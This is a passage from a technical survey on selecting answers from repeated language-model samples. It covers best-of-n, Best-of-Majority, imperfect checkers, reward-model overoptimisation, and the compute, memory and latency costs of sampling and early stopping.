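The last term limits the chance that the filter fails. With enough samples, the filter keeps the best answer and removes every answer with a probability below $p/4$. Any answer that remains makes up at least $p/4$ of the samples, so its squared error is at most $\epsilon^2/(p/4)$ and its error is at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{p}$. If such an answer outscores the best one, its true quality is lower by at most this error plus $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$.

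Best-of-n has no such protection. An answer that appears once in a thousand samples can have an error of 1 and add only 0.001 to $\epsilon^2$, and drawing more samples makes such an answer more likely to appear and be chosen. The team proves that in the worst case, the regret of best-of-n grows in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ until it reaches a constant.

Best-of-Majority is *minimax optimal*, meaning that no other method can have a better worst-case guarantee under the same assumptions, except by a constant factor. For any method, the team constructs a case in which the regret is at least proportional to $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+\epsilon/\sqrt{p}$. If the user can submit $k$ answers, the second term shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ in both results. Another method may still do better on ordinary problems.

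The bound is too loose to predict accuracy in practice. Bringing its last term below 0.05 takes about 620 samples on problem A and 13,600 on problem B. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the middle term is 0.37 on A and 1.41 on B, although regret can't exceed 1. The ideal threshold also depends on $p$, which the user doesn't know.

In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the answers and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained on mathematics, scored them. The team drew 2,000 samples per problem for GSM8K and 500 for the other two benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy for a single returned answer. For Best-of-Majority, it shows the range of accuracies over five thresholds from 0.3% to 1.5%.

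| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 82.7 | 86.4 | 36.7 |
| Best-of-n | 83.6 | 83.6 | 53.3 |
| Best-of-Majority | 85.3–86.2 | 86.0–87.4 | 50.0–56.7 |

The reward model beat voting by five problems out of 30 on the AIME but lost to it on MATH-500. Best-of-Majority was at least close to the better of the two on every benchmark. On the AIME, it led best-of-n by at most one problem and trailed it by one at two of the five thresholds. The best-of-n baseline was unusual because the team gave each final answer the average score of all samples that reached it. Averaging reduces the effect of a single inflated score, so ordinary best-of-n might have done worse.

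As the number of AIME samples increased from 100 to 2,000, best-of-n tended to get worse, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly steady from 200 samples on. The overall conclusion was the same with a weaker, general-purpose reward model.

The filter also removes rare right answers. When each method returned its ten best answers to each AIME problem, best-of-n included a right one for 73.3% of the problems, but Best-of-Majority with a threshold of 1.5% did so for only 60.0%. So on at least four of the 30 problems, the reward model ranked the right answer in the top ten, but that answer had fewer than eight of the 500 votes.

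## When the reward model or checker is wrong

### A checker that accepts some wrong answers

Someone with a checker can keep drawing samples until it accepts one. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones, known as false positives. On each draw, it accepts a right answer with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$. Otherwise it rejects the sample, with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$, and the user draws again. The first accepted answer is right if any number $j$ of rejections comes before a right answer, so its accuracy is

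$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\bigl[(1-p)(1-f)\bigr]^j\,p=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-f)}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If $f$ is 0.1, the ceiling is 81% on problem A, where $p$ is 0.3, and 17% on problem B, where $p$ is 0.02. A larger budget makes it more likely that the checker accepts something, but it can't raise the ceiling, because every new draw has the same odds of producing a right answer or a false positive. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the accuracy for a limit of $n$ samples as the ceiling multiplied by $1-[(1-p)(1-f)]^n$. The table shows the results in per cent.

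| Samples | Pass@n, problem A | Accuracy, problem A | Pass@n, problem B | Accuracy, problem B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 94 | 79 | 15 | 11 |
| 64 | over 99.9 | 81 | 73 | 17 |

The formula holds whichever wrong answers get through. If the checker always accepts the tempting mistake on problem A and rejects every other wrong answer, the ceiling is $0.3/(0.3+0.4)$, or 43%.

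Checkers can also reject right answers. If a checker accepts a share $\tau$ of them, the ceiling becomes $\tau p/(\tau p+(1-p)f)$. A proof checker that runs out of time on some valid proofs still has $f=0$, so drawing more samples makes up for its rejections. When $f$ is above zero, halving $\tau$ lowers the ceiling as much as doubling $f$. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) adds a term for systems that return a rejected answer when the checker accepts none, but that term vanishes as $n$ grows.

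*Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measured error rates for learned checkers. The table shows the results, in per cent, of applying two of them to problems A and B.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Ceiling, problem A | Ceiling, problem B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model judging MATH-500 answers | 33.6 | 16.2 | 52 | 5 |
| The reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0 | 39.2 | 93 | 38 |

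The stricter checker is far better for repeated sampling, although it rejects two fifths of the right answers. Its measured $f$ may be too favourable, because the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted and may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

Taking the majority verdict of several judges can reduce $f$, but whether it does depends on the questions. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The second increase is proportionally larger, so the extra judging didn't help. On the science questions of GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by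 a quarter and raised final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

### Why late successes are less reliable

On a single problem, the first accepted answer is as likely to be right on the fiftieth attempt as on the first. Across a benchmark, however, an accepted answer that took many attempts is more likely to be wrong, because the search ends early on easy problems, leaving mostly hard ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this with two kinds of programming task, using values based on tests of Llama 3.1 8B. A sample is right with probability 0.87 on 58% of tasks and 0.13 on the other 42%. The unit tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of all tasks on which the search ends at each attempt.

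| Attempt | Ends with a right program | Ends with a wrong program | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 42 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 62 |

With unlimited attempts, the share of tasks that end with a correct program rises from 56% to 72%, but the share that end with an undetected faulty one rises from 11% to 28%. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a faulty program does. If the harm equals the benefit of a correct program, the third attempt already does more harm than good. If the harm is twice the benefit, it is best to stop after one attempt, and if it is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

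Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, the programming problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex. They drew 200 programs per task, used the original unit tests as the checker, and used an extended set of tests, HumanEval+, to determine which programs were correct. A correct program earned 1 point, and a faulty one that passed the original tests incurred a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. If nothing passed, the score was 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even with no penalty for computation.

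The cost ratios are assumptions, and the team has no evidence about which ratio applies to real software. The best limit was also much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially at low costs, because their share of faulty programs rose only slowly with more attempts. The team found no explanation for this difference between models.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts re-examined answers that a checker had accepted and found that the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. Language-model judges underestimated the problem.

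### Weak models and incomplete tests

A cheap, weak model cannot always match an expensive, stronger one by making more attempts. If the strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the share of the weak model's accepted programs that are correct, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a similar extension of a set of simple Python problems. Several models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with an infinite budget.

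Part of this link follows from the formula, since a lower $p$ means a lower ceiling for the same $f$. But $f$ itself tends to be higher for strong models. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that strong models' mistakes are subtler. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, but their "false positive rate" is the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, while Iyengar's is the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept. The two findings can both hold, since a weak model with $p=0.1$ and $f=0.015$ has a ceiling of 88%, and a strong one with $p=0.9$ and $f=0.31$ has a ceiling of 97%.

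The size of the effect depends on the tests. One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also cut off their decimals, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs. Stroebl and colleagues attribute most of the link between weak models and false positives to tasks with poor tests, so more thorough tests would raise the ceiling. They used tests written by people and didn't study tests written by a language model for a new task.

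Tests can also be flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same program. Brown and colleagues found flaky tests in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. In two cases the task involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that didn't sort its output passed only by luck. Repeated sampling makes it more likely that some faulty program will pass. If each faulty program has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 will pass. However, removing the affected problems left the overall results similar.

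On CodeContests, the same team found the opposite error, where tests reject correct solutions. Of 122 problems with Python reference solutions, 35 had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one, and some test inputs break the rules stated in the problem.

### Why picking the highest score can backfire

As $n$ grows, accuracy on a single problem levels off with a pass-or-fail checker but can fall with a reward model that gives graded scores. The usual argument that it can fall has four premises.

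1. An answer's score is its true quality plus an error.
2. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer, and the highest of $n$ scores tends to rise with $n$.
3. A very high score can come from high quality or from a large positive error, so the returned answer tends to have a positive error.
4. Above some level, answers with higher scores are worse on average.

The first three premises imply only that the winner's score is too high. True quality falls only if the fourth also holds, which depends on how the errors are distributed.

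Suppose that quality $v$ and error $e$ are independent and normally distributed, and that the average error is zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[v]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,\bigl(s-\mathbb{E}[s]\bigr)$$

This always rises with $s$, so the fourth premise fails and more candidates always help. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. The best of eight candidates scores 2.0 standard deviations of quality above average, and its true quality is 1.0 above average. The best of 64 scores 3.3 above average, and its true quality is 1.7 above average.

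The result changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from errors. If these errors are independent of quality, the quality of the returned answer falls back towards average as $n$ grows. It can become worse than average only if the largest errors occur mainly on bad answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that errors can't cause a decline if they are independent of quality and very large ones are rare enough. The paper finds no sign of unusually frequent extreme scores in real reward models, and concludes that observed declines probably occur because errors are not independent of quality.

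For right-or-wrong answers, Iyengar proves that as n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the score range. Suppose the scores of right answers to problem A are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers have mean 0. The table shows the share of answers at a given score that are right.

| Score | Right, if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1 | Right, if it is 1.5 |
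|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 28% |
| 2 | 66% | 49% |
| 4 | 93% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 5% |

In the second case, about one answer in nine scores above 2, one in 320 above 4 and one in 3,200 above 5. Best-of-n therefore does well with around ten candidates but badly with thousands, even though right answers still score higher on average.

Learned judges make some of their errors on particular kinds of bad answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol or a generic opening phrase made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. Independent sampling doesn't search for these tricks, as reinforcement learning might, but drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them contains a trick by accident.

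### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests. They then ran best-of-n, using a smaller reward model to choose the answers, and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

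The gain in gold score followed a simple curve in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence bound $\log n-(n-1)/n$:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The formula peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. The team chose it using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks and smaller declines. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

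Gao and colleagues attribute the $\alpha$ term partly to ordinary noise, which only slows the gains. They attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$, the gain under this curve shrinks slowly once $n$ passes its best value. If the peak is at $n=64$, best-of-1,000 keeps 87% of the peak gain and best-of-60,000 keeps 40%. Best-of-8 falls short of the peak by about as much as best-of-1,000.

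The curve may not apply to reasoning, because it came from GPT-3-era models answering general requests and the gold model was itself a reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its formula, derived from information theory, explains 97–99% of the variation in the results.

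Best-of-n can also become less accurate on reasoning tasks, as Cobbe and colleagues found on grade-school mathematics. *RoBoN* (2025), which spreads the candidates over four language models, reports that ordinary best-of-n became significantly less accurate on MATH500 and Minerva when the number of candidates was large, in tests of up to 256. It gives reward hacking as the suspected cause.

### How much accuracy the errors can cost

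Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what any selection method can achieve with an imperfect reward model. The method can draw samples from a language model $\pi$, see how probable each is and get its score $\hat r$. It doesn't know the true reward, which lies between 0 and 1 in the simplest case. As in the analysis of Best-of-Majority, $\epsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error over the language model's own samples. Regret here is the shortfall in expected true reward compared with some good reference model $\pi^*$, rather than with the best possible answer. It depends on how often $\pi$ already produces the answers that $\pi^*$ would give, which the *coverage coefficient* measures:

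$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

For a right-or-wrong problem, let $\pi^*$ give only right answers, in the same proportions as $\pi$. Each right answer is then $1/p$ times as likely as before, so $C=1/p$, which is 3.3 on problem A and 50 on problem B. (This use of "coverage" is different from pass@k.)

For large enough $n$, the team proves that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

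$$\frac{C\log(1/\epsilon)}{n}+\epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term falls with $n$ because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make any answer up to $n$ times as likely. The mean squared error over the returned answers can therefore be as high as $n\epsilon^2$, and the average error as high as $\epsilon\sqrt n$. The team constructs cases in which regret grows this fast, up to logarithmic factors.

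Even with the best $n$, best-of-n has a regret of about $\epsilon^{2/3}$ or more in some cases. The team proves a lower limit for all methods that is proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt C$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $C$ is small, the two values are roughly 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower limit up to a constant. It doesn't always return the top answer, and instead draws an answer with probability

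$$\pi(y)\,\max\left\{0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

The user chooses $\beta$, which sets the degree of caution, and the method estimates the cutoff $\lambda$ from the samples so that the probabilities add to one. Suppose four samples score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.4, and the chances of picking the four answers are 62.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 0. Because $\beta$ limits how much more likely any answer can become, drawing more samples can't push the result below a guaranteed level.

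The team tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for each method compared with a single sample, with 8,192 candidates for best-of-n.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
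| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of method. Only the weakest reward model made best-of-n worse than a single sample on GSM8K, and most differences between the methods are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because it used the best value of $\beta$ while best-of-n used a fixed, very large $n$.

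### The case for ordinary best-of-n

Sriraman and Block reply that expected reward is often the wrong goal. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't change which answer best-of-n returns, but it changes the mean squared error. For tasks such as creative writing, people usually say only which of two answers they prefer, so a true numerical reward may not exist. They therefore measure the *win rate*, the probability that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh sample, with ties counting as half. Their measure of reward-model error, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, is essentially the share of sample pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order.

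Under these measures, the regret of best-of-n has one term that grows roughly as $n\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ and another that shrinks as better answers appear among the candidates. Sriraman and Block prove that no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee than best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who study average reward rather than win rate. A rare answer with a huge reward can raise the average a lot while barely changing the win rate.

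Best-of-n still gives worse answers if $n$ is too large, so the same paper also proposes a variant that returns a random answer from the top $n/M$ candidates. With $M=8$, it picks from the top 8 of 64 candidates, or the top 100 of 800. The guarantee no longer gets worse as $n$ grows, but $M$ now needs tuning just as $n$ did.

The invented scorer ranks a fifth of the wrong answers to problem A, or 14% of all samples, above the right ones. With this scorer, ordinary best-of-n never exceeds 46%. Picking at random from the top 44% of a large pool, which includes all the right answers, is right 68% of the time, even as the pool grows. 68% is also the most that a pass-or-fail checker with $f=0.2$ can reach, because the cutoff turns the scorer into such a checker. But picking from the top eighth is always wrong, because it contains no right answers. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to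 remain the usual choice where a decline at large $n$ isn't a concern.

### What this means for right-or-wrong answers

In both analyses, well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal when rewards are right-or-wrong. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, best-of-n falls short when $\pi^*$ raises the probability of some answers by a factor far larger than $C$. This can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because $\pi^*$ makes every right answer exactly $1/p$ times as likely. In Sriraman and Block's analysis, the two goals coincide because the win rate is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(\text{accuracy}-p)$, which increases with accuracy.

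For reasoning tasks with a single right answer, a cleverer rule for using the same scores therefore can't improve much on the worst-case guarantee, but a better scorer or a stronger language model can. A different rule may still do better on ordinary problems, as Best-of-Majority did on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues expect a larger gap between the methods when the grade depends on the whole proof as well as the final answer.

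Tuning $n$ well is difficult because the theoretical choice, which is proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)/p$, varies between problems. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and ignoring constants, it is about 8 on problem A and 115 on problem B, so a single $n$ for a whole benchmark is a compromise. The matching bound on regret, $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)/p}$, is 0.28 on A and 1.07 on B. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound on B gives no useful guarantee even at the ideal $n$.

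### Choosing n in practice

Nobody knows $p$ or $\epsilon$ for a new problem, but a user can measure the accuracy of best-of-n on similar problems with known answers. They draw a pool of samples for each problem, score the samples and use the best-of-n estimator to calculate the accuracy for every $n$ up to the pool size. They then pick the $n$ with the highest average accuracy and check it on problems they didn't use to choose it.

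*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best value the *hacking threshold* and gives a condition for it. If $r(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at score percentile $u$, the expected quality of best-of-n is $\int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$. Setting its derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

The factor $1+n\log u$ is positive only above the percentile $e^{-1/n}$, which is the 88th for $n=8$ and the 98th for $n=64$. Increasing $n therefore helps as long as answers above that percentile are better, in a weighted average, than those below it. For the overrating scorer on problem A, the two averages are equal at $n\approx3.1$.

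Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses labelled problems to choose several settings at once, including which models to sample from, how many samples to draw and how strict the checker should be. It typically drew 32 samples per problem on half of a benchmark and used the results to choose settings for the other half. Its best version for each task came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost 2.5 points or more on at least one task.

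In one of these tests, on SWE-Bench Verified, a language model estimated the chance that each software repair was correct. With one attempt, rejecting repairs rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected repairs were correct and there was no other attempt to use instead. SPLIT used no cutoff for one attempt, a lenient cutoff for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

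Extrapolating beyond the number of samples in the pool is risky. SPLIT's forecasts of the accuracy of picking the top-scoring repair for larger $n$ had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple fitted curve.

The right settings also depend on the scorer, the task and the language model. One combined score that Iyengar tested picked a right answer for 86–93% of MATH-500 problems but only about 43% of GPQA questions, where a single call to a judge did better. With a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the cutoff for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 did.

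## What each method costs

Choosing n by accuracy alone ignores the tokens that extra samples use, the work of scoring or checking the answers, the memory required and the time users wait.

### Counting the computation

A model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. All samples for a problem share the same prompt, so the software has to process it only once. The reward model, however, has to process every answer. If the prompt has $L_x$ tokens and the average answer $L_y$, the number of operations for best-of-n is about

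$$\underbrace{2P_g\,(L_x+nL_y)}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{2P_r\,n\,(L_x+L_y)}_{\text{scoring}}$$

where $P_g$ and $P_r$ are the sizes of the language model and the reward model.

Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers of 10,000 tokens each to a 1,000-token prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores them. Generation takes 10.3 quadrillion operations and scoring takes 2.8 quadrillion, so scoring adds about 27%. A single answer takes 0.7 quadrillion, so a majority vote over 16 answers takes 14.6 times as much computation as one answer, and best-of-16 takes 18.6 times as much.

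The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to all earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Brown and colleagues include a term for this work. For a typical 32-billion-parameter design with 64 layers, it would add about 12% to the computation needed for generation in the example.

Processing the prompt once instead of 16 times saves only 9% here, because the answers are much longer than the prompt. With a 10,000-token prompt and 500-token answers, it would save 89%.

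Scoring accounts for an even smaller share of the time than of the computation. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains that a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to generate new tokens one at a time. Writing a 10,000-token answer therefore takes 10,000 steps, while an ordinary reward model can score it in a single pass. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict loses this advantage.

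### Why parallel attempts take little extra time

To generate a token, a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most language models) must read all the model's weights from memory. When it generates a single answer, reading the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chip's computing power sits idle. A GPU that generates 16 answers together reads the weights once per step and uses them for all 16.

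In the simple model in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026), the time per step stays constant until the number of answers in progress reaches a break-even point $B_*$, then grows in proportion to that number. For weights stored in 16 bits, $B_*$ is the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its memory speed, which is about 153 for Nvidia's A100 and 295 for the H100. Answers for other users count towards $B_*$, so a busy server can run fewer extra attempts than a personal computer before each step slows down.

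The team measured the effect by running 60 short programming problems at once on an Nvidia B200, which has a $B_*$ of about 290. With a 7-billion-parameter model, four attempts per problem took 1.35 times as long as one, eight took 1.7 times, 16 took 3.1 times and 50 took 8.9 times. The simple model predicts 1.0, 1.7, 3.3 and 10.3. Across model sizes and benchmarks, 50 attempts used 7 to 19 times as much energy as one. A customer who pays a fixed price per token still pays about 16 times as much for 16 answers as for one.

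### Memory and long answers

The saving is smaller for reasoning models because their answers are long. The software stores intermediate results for each token in a *key–value cache* to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step. If each token takes $b$ bytes, the cache for $n$ finished answers takes $b\,(L_x+nL_y)$ bytes. A 32-billion-parameter model with a common design uses about 262,000 bytes per token, so the cache for the 16 answers in the example takes 42 GB, on top of 64 GB for the weights.

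The prompt appears only once in this formula because the samples can share its part of the cache. The vLLM software, described in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), divides the cache into small blocks, points every sample to the same prompt blocks, and copies a block only when a sample must write to it. But *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that with this kind of sharing, the chip still reads the shared part separately for each sample at every step.

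Each sample also has its own cache for the tokens it has generated, and the chip has to read each cache separately. *Decode Token Parallelism* (2026) measured the effect for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model with 32,000 tokens per answer. Increasing the number of simultaneous answers from 1 to 128 made the layers that mainly read weights only 1.24 times slower, but the layers that read the cache became 22 times slower.

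According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the text length at which the cache becomes the main burden is inversely proportional to the number of answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that length is about 15,000 tokens with 16 answers and 3,800 with 64. If reading memory is the only bottleneck, the 16 answers in the example take about 36% longer than one.

### Waiting for the longest attempt

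A majority vote or best-of-n normally has to wait for every sample to finish. If answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 10,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 2,000, the longest of 16 averages about 13,500 tokens. Wrong answers also tend to be longer. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model's wrong answers to one AIME problem averaged 42,500 tokens, compared with 35,300 for its right answers.

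The wait gets much longer when the cache fills the chip's memory. The software then has to pause some samples and either move their caches elsewhere or delete them and recompute them later. In the same test, samples spent about 40% of their time waiting.

Liang and colleagues reduced the wait by dropping weak samples early. They trained a small network to score each reasoning step from the language model's internal activations. Whenever memory filled up, the software deleted the sample with the lowest average score. It then chose an answer by a weighted vote over the remaining samples. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a single GPU.

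| Method | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens per problem | Seconds | GPQA Diamond accuracy | Tokens per problem | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 77.5% | 26,400 | 204 | 62.3% | 11,400 | 81 |
| Vote over 64 | 83.3% | 1,691,000 | 2,259 | 67.1% | 729,800 | 484 |
| Vote with early dropping | 85.0% | 989,700 | 891 | 68.2% | 635,700 | 378 |

On the AIME, the ordinary vote generated 64 times as many tokens as a single sample and took 11 times as long. Dropping samples cut the ordinary vote's time by 61% but improved its accuracy by only half a problem out of 30, so the main benefit is speed.

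### Stopping at the first accepted answer

A user with a checker can draw one sample at a time and stop when the checker accepts one. Attempt $j$ takes place only if the previous $j-1$ all failed, which has probability $(1-p)^{j-1}$. With a perfect checker and a limit of $k$ attempts, the expected number is therefore

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-p)^{j-1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}$$

With a limit of eight, the expected number of attempts is 3.1 on problem A, where $p$ is 0.3, and 7.5 on problem B, where $p$ is 0.02. The chance of success is the same as with eight parallel attempts. Stopping early saves many attempts on easy problems, few on hard ones, and none on problems the model can't solve.

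Drawing samples one at a time is slower. If each answer takes a minute, problem A takes 3.1 minutes on average and sometimes eight, while parallel attempts take little more than one. Drawing samples in batches is a compromise. With two batches of four, problem A needs the second batch only 24% of the time, so the user draws an average of five samples in 1.24 rounds. The user can also start all eight together and cancel the rest as soon as the checker accepts one, which avoids waiting for the longest attempt but saves less computation.

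### Stopping a vote early

A vote can also stop once its winner is fairly clear. A common rule, which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) credits to Aggarwal and colleagues, looks only at the votes for the two leading answers, $v_1$ and $v_2$. It starts with the assumption that the leader's true share of these votes, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After the votes, $\theta$ has the distribution

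$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(v_1+1,\;v_2+1)$$

and sampling stops when the probability that $\theta$ exceeds one half passes a threshold, usually 95%. If the first four samples agree, the probability is $1-0.5^5\approx0.97$ and the vote stops. If one sample disagrees, the leader needs six votes.

The software checks the result after every vote, so it has many chances to stop on a temporary lead. *BARS* (2026) describes a stricter rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, whose guarantee holds however often the software checks. Neither rule tests whether the leading answer is correct, so on problem A both may settle on the tempting mistake sooner.

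*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence in each answer. On five reasoning benchmarks, it reduced the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of a full vote. Drawing fewer samples doesn't always shorten the wait. *Funnel of Thoughts* points out that the rule of Aggarwal and colleagues assumes samples are drawn one at a time, while its own samples ran in parallel.

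Voting needs many more samples when the margin between the leading answers is small. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical results in which halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed for voting but only doubles it for best-of-n with a verifier.

### Stopping best-of-n early

For best-of-n, the question is whether another sample is likely to raise the top score enough to justify its cost. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a version of Pandora's box, a classic problem in economics about paying to open boxes with unknown prizes. If the distribution of scores $s$ is known and each sample costs $c$, the best rule is to stop at the first score above a threshold $t$ that satisfies

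$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(s-t,\,0)\bigr]=c$$

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side is $(1-t)^2/2$. If the compute for one sample is worth 0.02 points of score, the threshold is 0.8 and the user draws five samples on average. In practice, the distribution differs between prompts, so the method has to estimate it while sampling. On general requests, the method achieved the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with 15–35% fewer samples.

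Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar rule on mathematics in *BEACON*. Their method assumes normally distributed scores and draws three samples for a first estimate of the mean and spread. It then keeps sampling while the expected gain exceeds the cost, up to 32 samples. The table shows average accuracies over three sets of contest and competition problems.

| Language model | Best of 32 | Adaptive stopping | Average samples with adaptive stopping |
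|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

These savings look larger than those of Kalayci and colleagues, but accuracy also fell slightly. The comparison doesn't show how much of the saving comes from adapting to each problem, because a fixed limit of six or seven samples might also come close to best-of-32. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that drawing samples one by one can increase the wait, and suggest drawing them in batches.

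### Many samples from a small model or one from a large model

A 7-billion-parameter model can write four or five answers with the computation that a 32-billion-parameter model needs for one. If a perfect checker picks out the right answer, the small model needs a success rate of only about 18% per attempt to match, with equal computation, the large model on a problem that the large model solves 60% of the time.

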